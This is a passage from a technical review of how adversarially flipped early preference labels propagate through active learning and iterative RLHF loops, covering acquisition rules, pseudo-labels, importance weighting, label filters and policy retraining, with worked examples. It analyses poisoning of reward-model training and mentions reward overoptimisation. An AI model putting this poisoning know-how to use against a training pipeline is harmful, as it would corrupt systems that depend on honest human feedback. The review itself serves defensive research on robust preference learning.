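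APPO's efficiency guarantee limits the total number of queries to order $d^2/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest true gap between a best answer and a worse one. Because this bound does not depend on the number of rounds, running the algorithm longer is not guaranteed to add uncorrupted labels that would dilute the early false ones.

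Wu and Sun's algorithm has a similar query threshold that does not depend on the labels, but a flipped label can still affect queries by changing the policies that produce the trajectories. The algorithm compares a trajectory from the latest policy with one from the previous episode's policy. If false labels make successive policies settle on the same poor behaviour, the trajectories may differ so little that their uncertainty falls below the threshold. The random noise that the algorithm adds to its reward estimate makes this less likely because it keeps changing the policy while the estimate is uncertain.

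Ji and colleagues' practical algorithm, ADPO, replaces the matrix with the size of the predicted score gap. It builds on direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. If the gap is below $\Gamma$, ADPO asks a person. Otherwise it trains on the answer that the model already ranks higher, a pseudo-label. (The paper's formula prints the inequality the other way round, but its text and its query counts, which rise from 16,000 at $\Gamma = 1.0$ to 43,000 at 1.8, fit this reading.)

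The default threshold in the ADPO experiments is 1.5. In the one-feature example, two flipped labels produce a gap of 1.48, so ADPO would still request the next label from a person. Three flipped labels produce a gap of 1.76, so ADPO would stop requesting labels and supply the false one itself. If five similar comparisons followed and the model were refitted after each, the error would keep growing without any further flips by the adversary, with gaps of 1.97, 2.13, 2.26, 2.38 and 2.48. Two flipped labels and one honest label produce a gap of only 0.51, so a person would label the next comparison.

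Dropping the pseudo-labels would stop this growth but give somewhat worse results on clean data. ADPO reached an average benchmark score of 59.01 with 32,000 human labels, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with 62,000. Versions that discarded the confident pairs reached 58.44 to 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Discarding those pairs also would not correct the false ranking, because they would still receive no honest labels.

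### Rules that favour answers with high scores

In a dueling bandit, the learner chooses two options in each round, sees which one wins, and tries to choose good options as it learns. It can therefore stop comparing a good option if its estimate of that option is too low. The standard protection, called optimism, is to add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate and pick the option with the highest total.

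APPO does this with a bonus of $\beta\sqrt{z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z}$. Suppose it is choosing an answer to compare with the worse answer in pair 1. After three flips, A's estimated deficit is 1.76 and the square root is 0.55, so A can be chosen if $\beta$ exceeds about 3.2. After ten flips, the deficit is 2.65 and the square root is 0.31, so $\beta$ would have to exceed 8.5. Each flip lowers A's estimate and also reduces the bonus meant to compensate for a bad estimate.

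APPO has another safeguard, because it draws the opponent uniformly from all the answers. When it draws A, the falsely favoured answer is likely to be the other answer in the comparison, and an honest label can provide evidence against that answer. With $K$ possible answers, this happens in about one round in $K$ until the skipping threshold ends the labelling. An algorithm that drew both answers from those with high estimated scores would lack this safeguard.

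Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, query the pairs with the largest predicted gap, the opposite of smallest margin. They argue that a confident prediction offers the most to learn if it turns out to be wrong, because the training step is largest there. In the example, three unanimous flips leave pair 1 with the largest predicted gap, so this rule queries it first and finds the error. Three uncorrupted labels then move the estimate from −0.88 to −0.42, then −0.17, then 0. Bootstrap disagreement also starts with pair 1, but only because pair 2 has no labels yet.

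But the rule would ignore pair 2, whose predicted gap is zero, even if the model knew very little about it. The full algorithm first draws a fresh batch of prompts, keeps those on which the language model's answers vary most, and generates new pairs of answers. It then applies the rule, selecting the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. A prompt with a corrupted label has to pass the first filter to come up again, and annotators would probably see new answers to it. With GPT-4 as the labeller and models of about a billion parameters, the method raised win rates by 1–6% on average. No adversary corrupted these labels, so the experiment does not test how well the rule finds flipped ones.

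### When redirection reinforces the error

Redirection matters less if the comparisons chosen instead can correct the same weight. When each comparison gets only one label, as in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, other comparisons are the only way to correct it. Whether they can do so depends on the geometry of the features.

Das and colleagues' proof that random sampling can miss a prompt uses a geometry in which honest labels on a related pair do not correct a false ranking. Scaled to the present example, the true weights are (0.5, 0.87), pair 1 has feature difference (2, 0), and the related pair has (−1, 1.73). The first answer is better by 1 in both pairs. After three flipped labels on pair 1, the estimate is (−0.88, 0), which ranks pair 1 wrongly and the related pair correctly. An honest label on the related pair then raises the second weight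 but lowers the first to −0.96, making the false ranking of pair 1 more confident. Even with an unlimited number of honest labels on the related pair, the first weight would be −0.89, and the estimate would still rank pair 1 wrongly.

By contrast, one honest label on a pair with feature difference (1, 1.73) moves the first weight from −0.88 to −0.73. Even unlimited honest labels on that pair bring it only to −0.58, which still has the wrong sign, because the rest of the correction goes to the second weight. Honest labels on both related pairs together determine both weights, and enough of them bring the first weight to 0.5 without any new labels on pair 1.

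None of the eight rules can distinguish the helpful related pair from the harmful one at the start, because their predicted gaps (0.88 and −0.88) differ only in sign and their variances are equal. A loop that keeps both pairs in its pool and continues to sample uncertain directions will probably query both before long. If it settles early on one of them, it can make the original error slightly worse even when every label is honest.

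Early flipped labels change which comparisons the rule selects. This change reinforces the error when the flips agree, the rule avoids confident predictions, and the later comparisons do not correct the corrupted weight. Pseudo-labels strengthen the effect. The reinforcement does not occur if correct labels contradict the flips early, if the rule favors confident predictions, or if later comparisons cover the corrupted direction.

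An honest label can correct the model only as far as people can answer the question reliably. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025), on classification, assumes that labellers err more often on examples where the model's entropy is high. If that held for preferences, the queries that contradicted flips attract would get the least reliable answers. The assumption seems too pessimistic for corrupted pairs, because annotators do not see the model's prediction, so flips that push it towards 0.5 make the pair no harder to judge. Honest annotators choose A on pair 1 73% of the time, whatever the model predicts. The assumption fits real near-ties better, and smallest-margin rules also select those.

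The reliability of answers matters more when an algorithm constructs its own questions. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) models a user as a point in space, and the user prefers whichever item is nearer to that point. The method places two items on either side of its current estimate of the point, along the direction of greatest remaining uncertainty. If flipped answers shift the estimate, the next question shifts by the same amount.

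Under the usual Bradley–Terry version of this model, the displacement helps honest answers correct the estimate, because the user prefers the nearer item more clearly the further the true point lies to one side of the two items. Nadagouda and colleagues argue that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or entirely dissimilar, so in their model the noise grows with each item's distance from the user's true point. If the items are at distance 1 from the estimate and the noise level is 1, an honest answer favours the item nearer the true point 73% of the time when the estimate is off by 1 along the line between the items, 62% when it is off by 5, and 57% when it is off by 10. Honest answers would therefore correct large early errors most weakly, and they do not correct an error at right angles to the line between the items at all.

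Adding coverage to the score can help or hurt. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports that plain uncertainty scores selected redundant comparisons when annotators labelled a whole batch between updates. Its method adds a term that rewards prompts from thinly sampled regions of the language model's feature space, and needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on one dataset and 68% fewer on another. The term ignores preference labels, so flips cannot stop it from favouring regions that the loop has never sampled. But prompts with false labels still count as coverage, so the term also lowers the priority of prompts near them. After contradicted flips, redundant selection would be useful because it would send many similar comparisons to honest annotators at once.

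## Known sampling-bias failures of active learning, and how false labels differ from missing ones

Active learners can fail even when every label is correct. As a learner picks its own examples, its training set becomes less and less like the examples it will be tested on, a mismatch called sampling bias. The best-studied cases come from classification and experimental design. Nobody tampered with the labels in these cases, so they provide a baseline for separating the harm caused by selection alone from the harm added by false labels.

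### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes a learner that settles on the wrong answer however many correct labels it gets. Its examples lie along a line in four groups. The two outer groups hold 45% of the examples each, and the two inner groups hold 5% each. The learner has to choose a threshold, predicting minus to its left and plus to its right.

The far-left group is all minus, and the inner-left and far-right groups are all plus. Dasgupta's error rates are consistent with an inner-right group whose left half is minus and whose right half is plus. The best threshold, $w^*$, therefore lies between the far-left and inner-left groups. It misclassifies only the minus half of the inner-right group, for an error of 2.5%.

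Five random seed labels have a 59% chance of all coming from the two large groups. If they do, the first boundary falls near the middle of the line, inside the inner-right group. The learner queries the example closest to the boundary, and this example and all later ones come from that same group. The queries converge to $w$, the point inside the group where the labels change from minus to plus. A threshold at $w$ misclassifies the whole inner-left group, for an error of 5%.

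More labels only help the learner locate $w$ more precisely. Small adjustments don't help either, because moving the threshold left from $w$ raises the error to 7.5% in the gap between the inner groups before lowering it to 2.5%. Even a lucky label from the inner-left group would change little. After 100 queries around $w$, about 50 of the labels are minus, and $w^*$ gets all of those wrong. The learner would need 51 labels from the inner-left group before $w^*$ fitted its data better.

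The failure also requires a model that cannot fit the data, and in this example no threshold classifies all four groups correctly. If the inner-right group were all plus, the same queries would return plus labels, the boundary would move left, and the learner would reach the inner-left group.

The DHM algorithm avoids this failure. It keeps every threshold whose error on the data so far is close to the best, and requests a point's label whenever the remaining thresholds would label it differently. Seed labels from the outer groups don't rule out any of the thresholds between those groups, so the algorithm also queries the inner-left group. When the remaining thresholds all give a point the same label, the algorithm assigns that label itself, which keeps the groups in their original proportions.

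This protection works against missing labels but can fail when a label is false. Suppose the seed set does include an inner-left example, and an adversary flips its label from plus to minus. CAL, the simpler algorithm on which DHM builds, keeps only the thresholds that agree with every label. The false minus eliminates all thresholds to the left of that example, including $w^*$, and no later label can restore them. DHM allows some disagreement, so it can still work despite a few flips.

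A flipped label does the most damage where active learning saves the most labels. If some threshold fits the data perfectly, binary search finds it among a million examples with about 20 labels. Suppose the true threshold lies 30% of the way along the line. The correct label at the median is plus, but if it is flipped to minus, the search moves into the right half. Every correct label there is plus, so the search ends just above the median and misclassifies 20% of the examples. All 19 correct labels are consistent with the false one. In the worst case, flipping the first label misclassifies half the examples, and flipping the tenth misclassifies 0.1%. If the first annotator had not answered, the search would have needed one more question.

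### Missed clusters and unlucky seed sets

Tomanek, Laws and colleagues studied the same problem in text in *On Proper Unit Selection in Active Learning* (2009). They use the term "missed cluster effect", from a 2006 paper on text classification by Schütze and colleagues. If the seed labels omit a whole group of examples, the classifier may be wrongly confident about that group, and a rule that selects uncertain examples then avoids it.

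Their experiments used named entity recognition, in which a classifier marks the words that name things such as people or diseases. The hardest test mixed newswire with biomedical text. Of its 343,773 words and punctuation marks, 18,959 belonged to mentions of malignancies and only 2,008 to mentions of people, and no sentence contained both. The seed set was 20 sentences that mentioned neither.

From this start, a smallest-margin learner that selected 200 words per round ignored the people for over 4,000 words, or about twenty rounds. A version that selected whole sentences ignored them for almost 30,000 words. Stopping the run before then would have produced a reasonably good classifier for malignancies that had learned nothing about people.

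The classifier confidently misclassified people, probably because it treated their names as ordinary words. This changed by accident when it classified a few names as malignancies with low confidence and so queried them. The correct labels lowered its confidence about other names, which led to more queries, and its accuracy on people then rose steeply.

People appear in 974 of the 13,804 sentences, so a random seed set of 20 sentences has about a 23% chance of containing none. When the learner selected whole sentences from this mixed text, it did worse than random selection with every kind of seed set except the one rich in people.

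Selecting whole sentences worked much better on a purely biomedical text, where 26% of the sentences that mentioned a gene or protein also mentioned a genetic variation, the rarer class. Sentences chosen because the model was uncertain about their genes also brought in labels for variations. Preference comparisons may offer some of the same protection, because two whole answers usually differ in many features. However, the annotator gives only one label per comparison, whereas Tomanek and colleagues got one for each word.

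All the seed labels in these experiments were correct. If the seed sentences had contained people's names labeled as ordinary words, the classifier would have started with false evidence that such names were ordinary words. It might still have queried some names by accident, but the first correct labels would have had to outweigh the false ones, so accuracy would probably have risen later and less steeply.

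### When the model is wrong

Bayesian adaptive design chooses each question by its expected information gain. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) tested this method when no setting of the model's parameters matches the process that produces the answers. They simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 questions each. With the right kind of model, adaptive questions reduced the error faster than random ones, and both reached the same level of error. When they fitted a straight line to data from a curve, adaptive questions led to a larger error than random ones.

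For example, the most informative points for fitting a straight line are the two ends of the range. If the true function is $y = x^2$ between 0 and 1, a line fitted only to the ends is $y = x$, with a mean squared error of 1/30 over the range. The best line for the whole range is $y = x - 1/6$, with an error of 1/180. Fitting only the ends therefore gives six times the error of the best line, even though every measurement is correct.

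Adaptive questions also gave systematically worse predictions than random ones in simulated preference learning. Each question offered a choice between no change and a gamble, drawn from a set of 200 gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, in which losses count for more than gains and people misjudge probabilities. The model used a version of expected utility theory with a single parameter and no loss aversion. For an even chance of winning or losing $10, this model predicts 50% acceptance whatever its parameter, but a simulated person with mid-range parameters accepts 33% of the time.

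The bias generally grew with the distance between the model and the truth. In linear regression, this happens because any unrepresentative sample biases a badly wrong model more. It can't be because a worse model selects worse questions, since the questions don't depend on the answers.

In the gamble experiments, Sloman and colleagues reduced the bias by assuming more noise than the answers contained. They multiplied the difference in value by 0.1 before converting it into a choice probability. The same change would help in the three-flip example, where the three false labels would move the prediction for A only to 0.49 instead of 0.15. Smallest-margin selection would then return to pair 1 after about 16 labels on pair 2, on average, whereas with the correct noise level it never returns in roughly seven runs out of eight. However, uncorrupted labels also count for less, so the model learns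 more slowly.

### Errors that add up or cancel

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, separate the error of a wrong model into three terms. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the closest function that the model can represent, and $\hat f$ the function it learned. Averaged over the test points,

$$\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - f^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)]$$

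The misspecification term, $\mathbb{E}[(\bar f - f^*)^2]$, stays the same whatever data the learner collects. The estimation term, $\mathbb{E}[(\hat f - \bar f)^2]$, depends on the training data. The product at the end is the amplification term, which is positive if the learned function errs in the same direction as the best available one and negative if the two errors offset each other. In linear regression it is zero because the two errors are orthogonal.

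The direction of label flips matters because of the amplification term. Suppose the best available reward model overstates the gap between a long answer and a short one by 0.3. Flips that push the estimate up by another 0.2 raise the squared error for that pair from 0.09 to 0.25, and amplification accounts for 0.12 of that 0.16 increase. Flips of the same strength in the other direction would lower the squared error to 0.01. An adversary therefore gains most from flips that push in the same direction as the model's existing bias.

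Tang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error that includes a factor for the worst mismatch between testing and training. If some region appears 20 times as often in testing as in the queries, that factor is at least 20. Their acquisition rule, R-IDeA, combines expected information gain with a term for similarity to the test distribution and a term for points likely to offset the model's bias.

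They tested the rule with wrong models on three tasks: fitting a curve, locating two signal sources, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. The rule had the lowest error in the main comparison for each task. In the last two tasks, it also had the least representative training points, so its advantage there did not come from representativeness alone. The results depended on tuning, and some settings did worse than random sampling.

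Flipped labels would weaken the bound because its proof assumes that labels at any point average to the true function, which flips violate. They would also weaken the rule because R-IDeA needs an estimate of $\bar f$, which it gets by fitting another model to the same labels, so flips would distort that estimate.

### How far a flip resembles a wrong model

A learner that ignores flips has the wrong model of its labels. Suppose an adversary reverses each label with probability 0.1. The share of labels for the better answer is then $0.1 + 0.8p$, where $p$ is the share without flips. True score differences of 1 and 3 then appear to be 0.78 and 1.83. The larger apparent difference is only 2.4 times the smaller, instead of three times, so a Bradley–Terry model with a single weight cannot fit both pairs.

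The learner's choice of pairs then affects its estimate, as in the experiments of Sloman and colleagues. If the true weight is 1, a learner that queries only the pair with the smaller difference estimates 0.78, and one that queries only the other pair estimates 0.61. Without flips, the estimate from either pair would approach 1 given enough labels.

The resemblance is weaker when the flips stop after the first rounds. A straight line remains the wrong model for a curve however long the experiment runs, but preference labels collected after the corruption ends follow the Bradley–Terry model again, so enough of them on the right comparisons can lead to the true weights.

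The remedies for missing and false labels also differ. In the curve example, each measurement is correct, and a quadratic would match the curve exactly after one more measurement between the two ends. But a more flexible reward model would fit the flipped labels more closely. Random selection does not remove false labels from the seed set, though it continues to collect honest labels from across the pool.

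### An unseen comparison and a falsely labelled one

An unlucky start leaves the learner without evidence about some comparisons, whereas a flipped label gives it false evidence about them. The one-feature example, again with a true score difference of 1 in favour of answer A, shows how the effects differ.

| Pair 1 | No labels yet | After three flips |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of θ | 0 | −0.88 |
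| Probability that A wins | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Variance of θ | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Parameter-variance score | 4.00 | 1.60 |
| Average number of honest labels until A ranks first | 2.2 | 8.7 |

Without labels, the smallest-margin and parameter-variance rules both give the pair high priority. Three flipped labels lower its priority under both rules. They also raise the number of honest labels needed to correct the ranking, because votes for A must first cancel the false ones.

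The missing-label failures occurred because the models' outputs did not reflect this kind of uncertainty. Tomanek and colleagues' classifier had no labels for people's names and applied to them what it had learned from other words. Dasgupta's learner likewise extended a single boundary across a group it had never queried. A reward model can make the same mistake when an unlabelled comparison shares features with labelled ones.

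A record of past queries can reveal regions the learner has never queried, even without the labels, but it can't reveal regions with flipped labels, because the learner has already queried those and they appear covered.

Random exploration helps in both cases, but it takes longer after flipped labels. Suppose comparisons like pair 1 make up 5% of the pool, the loop uses a tenth of its labels on random comparisons, and its acquisition rule never selects comparisons like pair 1. One label in 200 then goes to such a comparison. On average, the loop needs about 430 labels in total to rank A first if it starts with no evidence, and about 1,730 if it starts with three flipped labels.

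### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for selection by giving more weight to examples that the learner was unlikely to query. In the version by Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, examples arrive one at a time. The learner computes a query probability $p_t$ for each and decides at random, with that probability, whether to request the label. It then estimates the loss of a hypothesis $h$ as

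$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t), y_t)$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner requested the label and 0 otherwise. Since $Q_t$ equals 1 with probability $p_t$, the average of $Q_t/p_t$ is 1. The estimate is therefore correct on average for the examples that arrived, including those the learner did not query.

In Dasgupta's four groups, this is enough to recover the better threshold. Suppose 10,000 examples arrive, and the learner queries the inner-right group with probability 1 and the others with probability 0.05. It gets about 25 labels from the inner-left group and 250 from the minus half of the inner-right group. Without weights, $w$ makes 25 errors and $w^*$ makes 250, so the learner chooses $w$. With weights, each of the 25 inner-left labels counts 1/0.05 = 20 times. The weighted error is then 500 for $w$ and still 250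 for $w^*$, so the learner chooses $w^*$.

The weights correct how often the learner queries an example, but they have no effect on whether its label is true. If $c_t$ marks a flip, as before, the same cancellation gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell(h(x_t), y_t \oplus c_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(x_t), y_t \oplus c_t)\big]$$

The estimate is now correct on average for the corrupted labels. A flipped label on an example with query probability 0.05 gets weight 1/0.05 = 20, the same as a correct label would.

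When labels carry large weights, a few flips can change which threshold the learner selects. Each flip among the 25 inner-left labels removes 20 weighted errors from $w$ and adds 20 to $w^*$. Seven flips lower the total for $w$ from 500 to 360 and raise the total for $w^*$ from 250 to 390, so the learner again selects $w$, the worse threshold. If annotators had labelled all 10,000 examples, the same reversal would have taken 126 flips.

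The earliest flips will usually have smaller weights than later ones. One rule of Beygelzimer and colleagues sets $p_t$ to the largest difference in loss between the hypotheses that remain plausible. Many hypotheses remain at the start, so the query probabilities are high and the weights are close to 1. Early flips matter less through their own weights than through their effect on later query probabilities, which fall wherever the false labels have made the remaining hypotheses agree.

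Once the corruption stops, large weights can speed up the correction. Suppose the three flips on pair 1 had weight 1, and the loop later queries the pair with probability 0.05, so that a new vote has weight 20. A single honest vote for A then moves the estimate from −0.88 to 0.87. But 27% of honest annotators choose the other answer, and one such vote moves the estimate to −1.65. The correction is unreliable because it depends on so few labels.

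A general guarantee from Beygelzimer and colleagues requires every query probability to stay above some minimum, $p_{\min}$. In the worst case, the learner needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning, or 800 times for a minimum of 0.05. Their rule based on differences in loss has a better guarantee without a fixed minimum. Many preference learners always query the highest-scoring comparison. Every other comparison then has zero probability of being queried in that round, and weighting the collected labels cannot correct for the missing ones.

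In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) adapted the weights to learners that choose from a fixed pool. They suggest making the selection partly random so that any example could be chosen. If the learner labels only a small part of the pool, an example drawn at a twentieth of the uniform rate gets a weight of about 20. The estimate leaves out the loss on examples that the rule can never select.

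The weights improved linear regression in the experiments. However, Bayesian neural networks that classified images performed about the same with the weights as without them, or slightly worse, even though the weights removed the sampling bias. Active learning selects unusually hard examples, which makes the estimated loss too high. Overfitting makes the loss on the training data too low. In the neural networks, these errors partly cancelled, so removing the sampling bias left more of the overfitting uncorrected. The linear model overfitted very little, so it benefited from the correction.

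Reward models could resemble either case. A model that trains only a final linear layer is similar to the regression case, at least when it has many more labels than features. If the whole network is retrained on a few hundred labels, it can overfit more easily, and weights of 20 could make it fit a few flipped labels especially closely.

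## How damage grows when the policy and the label filter are retrained

In most of the examples so far, false labels changed which comparisons the loop picked from a fixed pool. In RLHF, the pool also changes, because each new policy (the model that writes the answers) supplies the next answers to compare. Some systems also use a filter to discard new labels to which the reward model gives a low probability. The policy and the filter both depend on the reward model, so even after the adversary has stopped, early flips can keep affecting which answers are compared and which labels are kept.

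After the label flips end, the damage persists if the loop stays equally far behind an uncorrupted run, and grows if the loop falls further behind even though no new labels are corrupted.

### The policy stops producing the better answer

RLHF usually trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ that keeps it close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective is

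$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In this example, the reference policy writes A and B, the better and worse answers in pair 1, equally often. After three flips, the reward model scores A 1.76 below B, so the new policy writes A less often. The numbers below are again invented for illustration.

| Penalty strength β | Share of A in the new policy's answers | Chance that two draws include both A and B | Chance that sixteen draws include both |
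|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 25% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 37% |
| 0.25 | 0.09% | 0.17% | 1.4% |

An acquisition rule can pick only from pairs that the policy has generated. In a batch of twenty pairs with $\beta = 1$, about five compare A with B. If four of those five honest labels favour A, the estimate returns to a tie. With $\beta = 0.25$, there is a 97% chance that none of the twenty pairs compares A with B. Every pair then compares two copies of the same answer, so the labels carry no information about $\theta$ and the estimate stays at −0.88.

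In this case the reward model's error stays the same, but the policy's error can still grow. Many iterative systems apply the penalty relative to the previous round's policy instead of the original reference, so each round multiplies the odds of A by the same factor again. With $\beta = 1$ and no correcting label, the share of A falls from 15% to 2.9%, 0.5% and 0.09% over the next three rounds. If each round starts again from the reference policy, the share stays at 15%.

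A stronger penalty weakens this path, and so does drawing more answers per prompt. Asghari and colleagues draw sixteen. Taking one answer in each pair from the reference policy would be more reliable. In the example, half of all pairs would then compare A with B, whatever the new policy had learned.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared restarting each round from the base policy with continuing from earlier fine-tuned policies, over four rounds. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced human annotators, and none of its labels were flipped. The pairs it labelled came from the current policy without an acquisition rule. Overoptimisation, in which a policy's score rises without a real gain in quality, tended to shrink from round to round. Restarting from the base policy was robust but limited how far the policy could improve.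 Policies that started from earlier fine-tuned ones often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so early damage can persist in the policy even while the reward model improves.

Wolf and colleagues also found that training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest round. The choice is harder when some early labels were flipped, because keeping all the data also keeps those false labels. Using only the latest round removes them, but leaves the reward model with no evidence about answers that the current policy no longer produces.

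### Why retraining may not correct an overrated answer

If the policy produces many copies of an overrated answer, honest annotators will compare that answer often, which ought to bring its score down. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, work out what a policy would do if its training took this later correction into account. In the simplest version of their theory, the reward model learns from numerical ratings, and the far-sighted policy maximises

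$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \big(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\; \bar g^\top H^{-1} \nabla r(x,y)$$

Here $U$ is the answer's true value, $\nabla r$ is the gradient of its score with respect to the reward model's parameters, and $\bar g$ is the average of that gradient over the policy's answers. As before, $H$ is the second derivative of the reward model's loss. When the reward model overrates an answer and $\bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla r$ is positive, the second term subtracts the average reward the policy would lose once the reward model had learned from that answer.

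Standard iterative RLHF maximises $r$ alone, so nothing discourages the policy from concentrating on overrated answers. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, in which the policy produces poor answers with high scores and retraining on them reinforces the errors. Their small-scale tests suggest that collapse is especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent the true values, because such a model can fit the few kinds of answer that the policy still produces and remain wrong about the rest. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented collapse in simulations and improved the answers of a one-billion-parameter language model.

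The theory assumes truthful feedback on answers sampled from the policy, with no active selection. It also assumes that the reward model is refit only to the current policy's answers. Early flipped labels would then no longer be in the training data, and could affect later rounds only through the policy they helped train. If the reward model can represent the true scores and the policy still produces both answers, truthful labels should correct the error. The damage could grow if the reward model can't represent those scores.

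Damage that grows in early rounds can also shrink in later ones. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) started from preference data in which the chosen answer often carried a bias that the rejected one lacked. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and a new reward model was trained on the old and new rankings together. The experiment used no acquisition rule, and the bias came from the preference data, not from labels flipped by an adversary. The share of biased outputs rose rapidly towards 100% in the early rounds. Later rounds suppressed the bias, with some loss of quality.

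The paper attributes the reversal to the policy having become so biased that most new comparisons were between two biased answers. Pairs in which only the chosen answer was biased therefore made up a smaller share of the data. In the one-feature example, pairs of two biased answers are uninformative and would leave $\theta$ unchanged, so the reversal may depend on how a neural reward model trains on mixed data, or on the few remaining pairs whose answers differed in the bias.

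### Continuous corruption and early corruption in a retrained generator

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a generator that is retrained each round directly on the outputs users choose. Users choose from random samples of its outputs, with no acquisition rule. In each round, some users are malicious and choose by a different set of scores.

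Their selection model makes it possible to work out what would happen if the corruption stopped. Suppose users see two samples at a time, the generator produces only answers A and B, and $q$ is the share of A. If users pick A from a mixed pair with probability $s$, the share in the next version is

$$q' = q^2 + 2q(1-q)\,s$$

With a true score difference of 1, $s$ is 0.73 for honest users and 0.27 for users who reverse that preference. Starting from 50%, three rounds of reversed choices reduce the share of A to 38%, 28% and then 18%. Honest choices then raise it to 25%, 34%, 44% and 56%, so the early damage fades, but three rounds of it take four rounds to undo. The damage can become permanent when the generator is trained on a finite sample. When A makes up 1% of the output, a batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing none, and a generator trained on that batch may stop producing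 A. Once $q$ is zero, it stays zero under the formula, whatever users prefer.

Wei and Zhang's general result has the same form. The change in the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the true score, depends on the variance of $e^r$ among the outputs, weighted by the share of honest users, and on the covariance between $e^r$ and its malicious counterpart, weighted by the share of malicious users. If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed. If the malicious users leave, only the variance term remains, and it is positive as long as the generator still produces outputs with different true scores.

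In their experiments, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures per round, and 25,000 of them were used to train it for the next round. Simulated users preferred some of the ten picture classes to others. An attacker flipped 20% of the preference pairs, chosen to make the covariance as negative as possible, and renewed the attack as the generator changed. The average score fell round after round, and the generator ended up producing mostly the three least preferred classes. When 20% of pairs were flipped at random instead, the score first rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs.

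A single round of targeted flips lowered the average score from 6.36 to between 5.47 and 5.65, on a scale from 1 to 10. The score fell further with further attacks, so this does not show that the damage from one early attack would keep growing by itself. Mixing in real pictures moved the output back towards the real distribution of classes, but not towards what users preferred.

### The filter discards honest labels

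A label filter usually treats labels that the model fits badly as suspect. This often works in a fixed dataset with a minority of random flips, because the model learns mainly from correct labels. If the first labels are false, the model learns from those instead, and the filter can flag correct labels and keep false ones.

Suppose the filter acts on any label that the reward model gives a probability below 0.2. After three flips on pair 1, a vote for A has probability 0.15 and a vote for B 0.85. Suppose the loop now collects 20 honest labels on the pair, and 15 of them favour A, about the expected number.

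| What the filter does with improbable labels | Votes for A used | Votes for B used | Estimate of θ | Probability that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 15 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Discards them | 0 | 8 | −1.24 | 0.08 |
| Reverses them | 0 | 23 | −1.65 | 0.04 |

The damage grows in the last two rows without any further flips. The filter keeps the labels from the five honest annotators who preferred B and discards those from the fifteen who preferred A. Rechecking the discarded labels after each refit does not help, because the new model gives them an even lower probability. The filter also cancels the advantage of acquisition rules that return to pair 1, since honest labels favoring A no longer reach the reward model.

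One honest label among the first three would prevent this, because votes for A would then have a probability of 0.38 and the filter would keep them. The number of discarded labels can also signal the problem. The filter discards fifteen labels in twenty, but it would discard about three if the model were right about pair 1. The excess shows only that the model and the new labels conflict. A few labels from trusted annotators could show which is wrong.

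### RIME and the need for a good start

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a label filter for preference-based reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated robots. A label to which the reward model gives probability $P$ has a loss of $-\ln P$. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below a moving threshold and reverses those whose loss exceeds 6.9 (a probability below 0.1%). The moving threshold includes an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour, because a new policy produces movements that the reward model has not seen and may fit badly even when their labels are correct. The allowance starts large and shrinks, which keeps more correct labels early in training but also lets more flipped ones through.

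In the main experiments, a simulated teacher reversed each answer with a fixed probability throughout the run, and the loop chose queries by ensemble disagreement. Because the corruption was continuous, the results cannot separate the effect of the first flips from that of later ones.

The robots first explored varied movements without any preference labels. When training on preferences started, with 30% of labels reversed, performance dropped sharply on two walking tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to PEBBLE, the earlier method they built on, which keeps the policy learned during this exploration but resets the network that predicts long-run reward. That network then learns from a reward model trained on noisy labels, and its errors erase what the policy had learned.

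Their remedy is a warm start, which trains the reward model during the practice phase to match the exploration bonus. This bonus uses no preference labels, so flipped labels cannot corrupt it. The warm start made the drop smaller and the recovery faster. The table gives average returns for Walker, a walking task, and success rates in percent for Button Press, a robot-arm task, over five runs.

| Version | Walker, 10% flips | Walker, 30% flips | Button Press, 10% flips | Button Press, 30% flips |
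|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no warm start | 749 | 431 | 93.1 | 22.0 |
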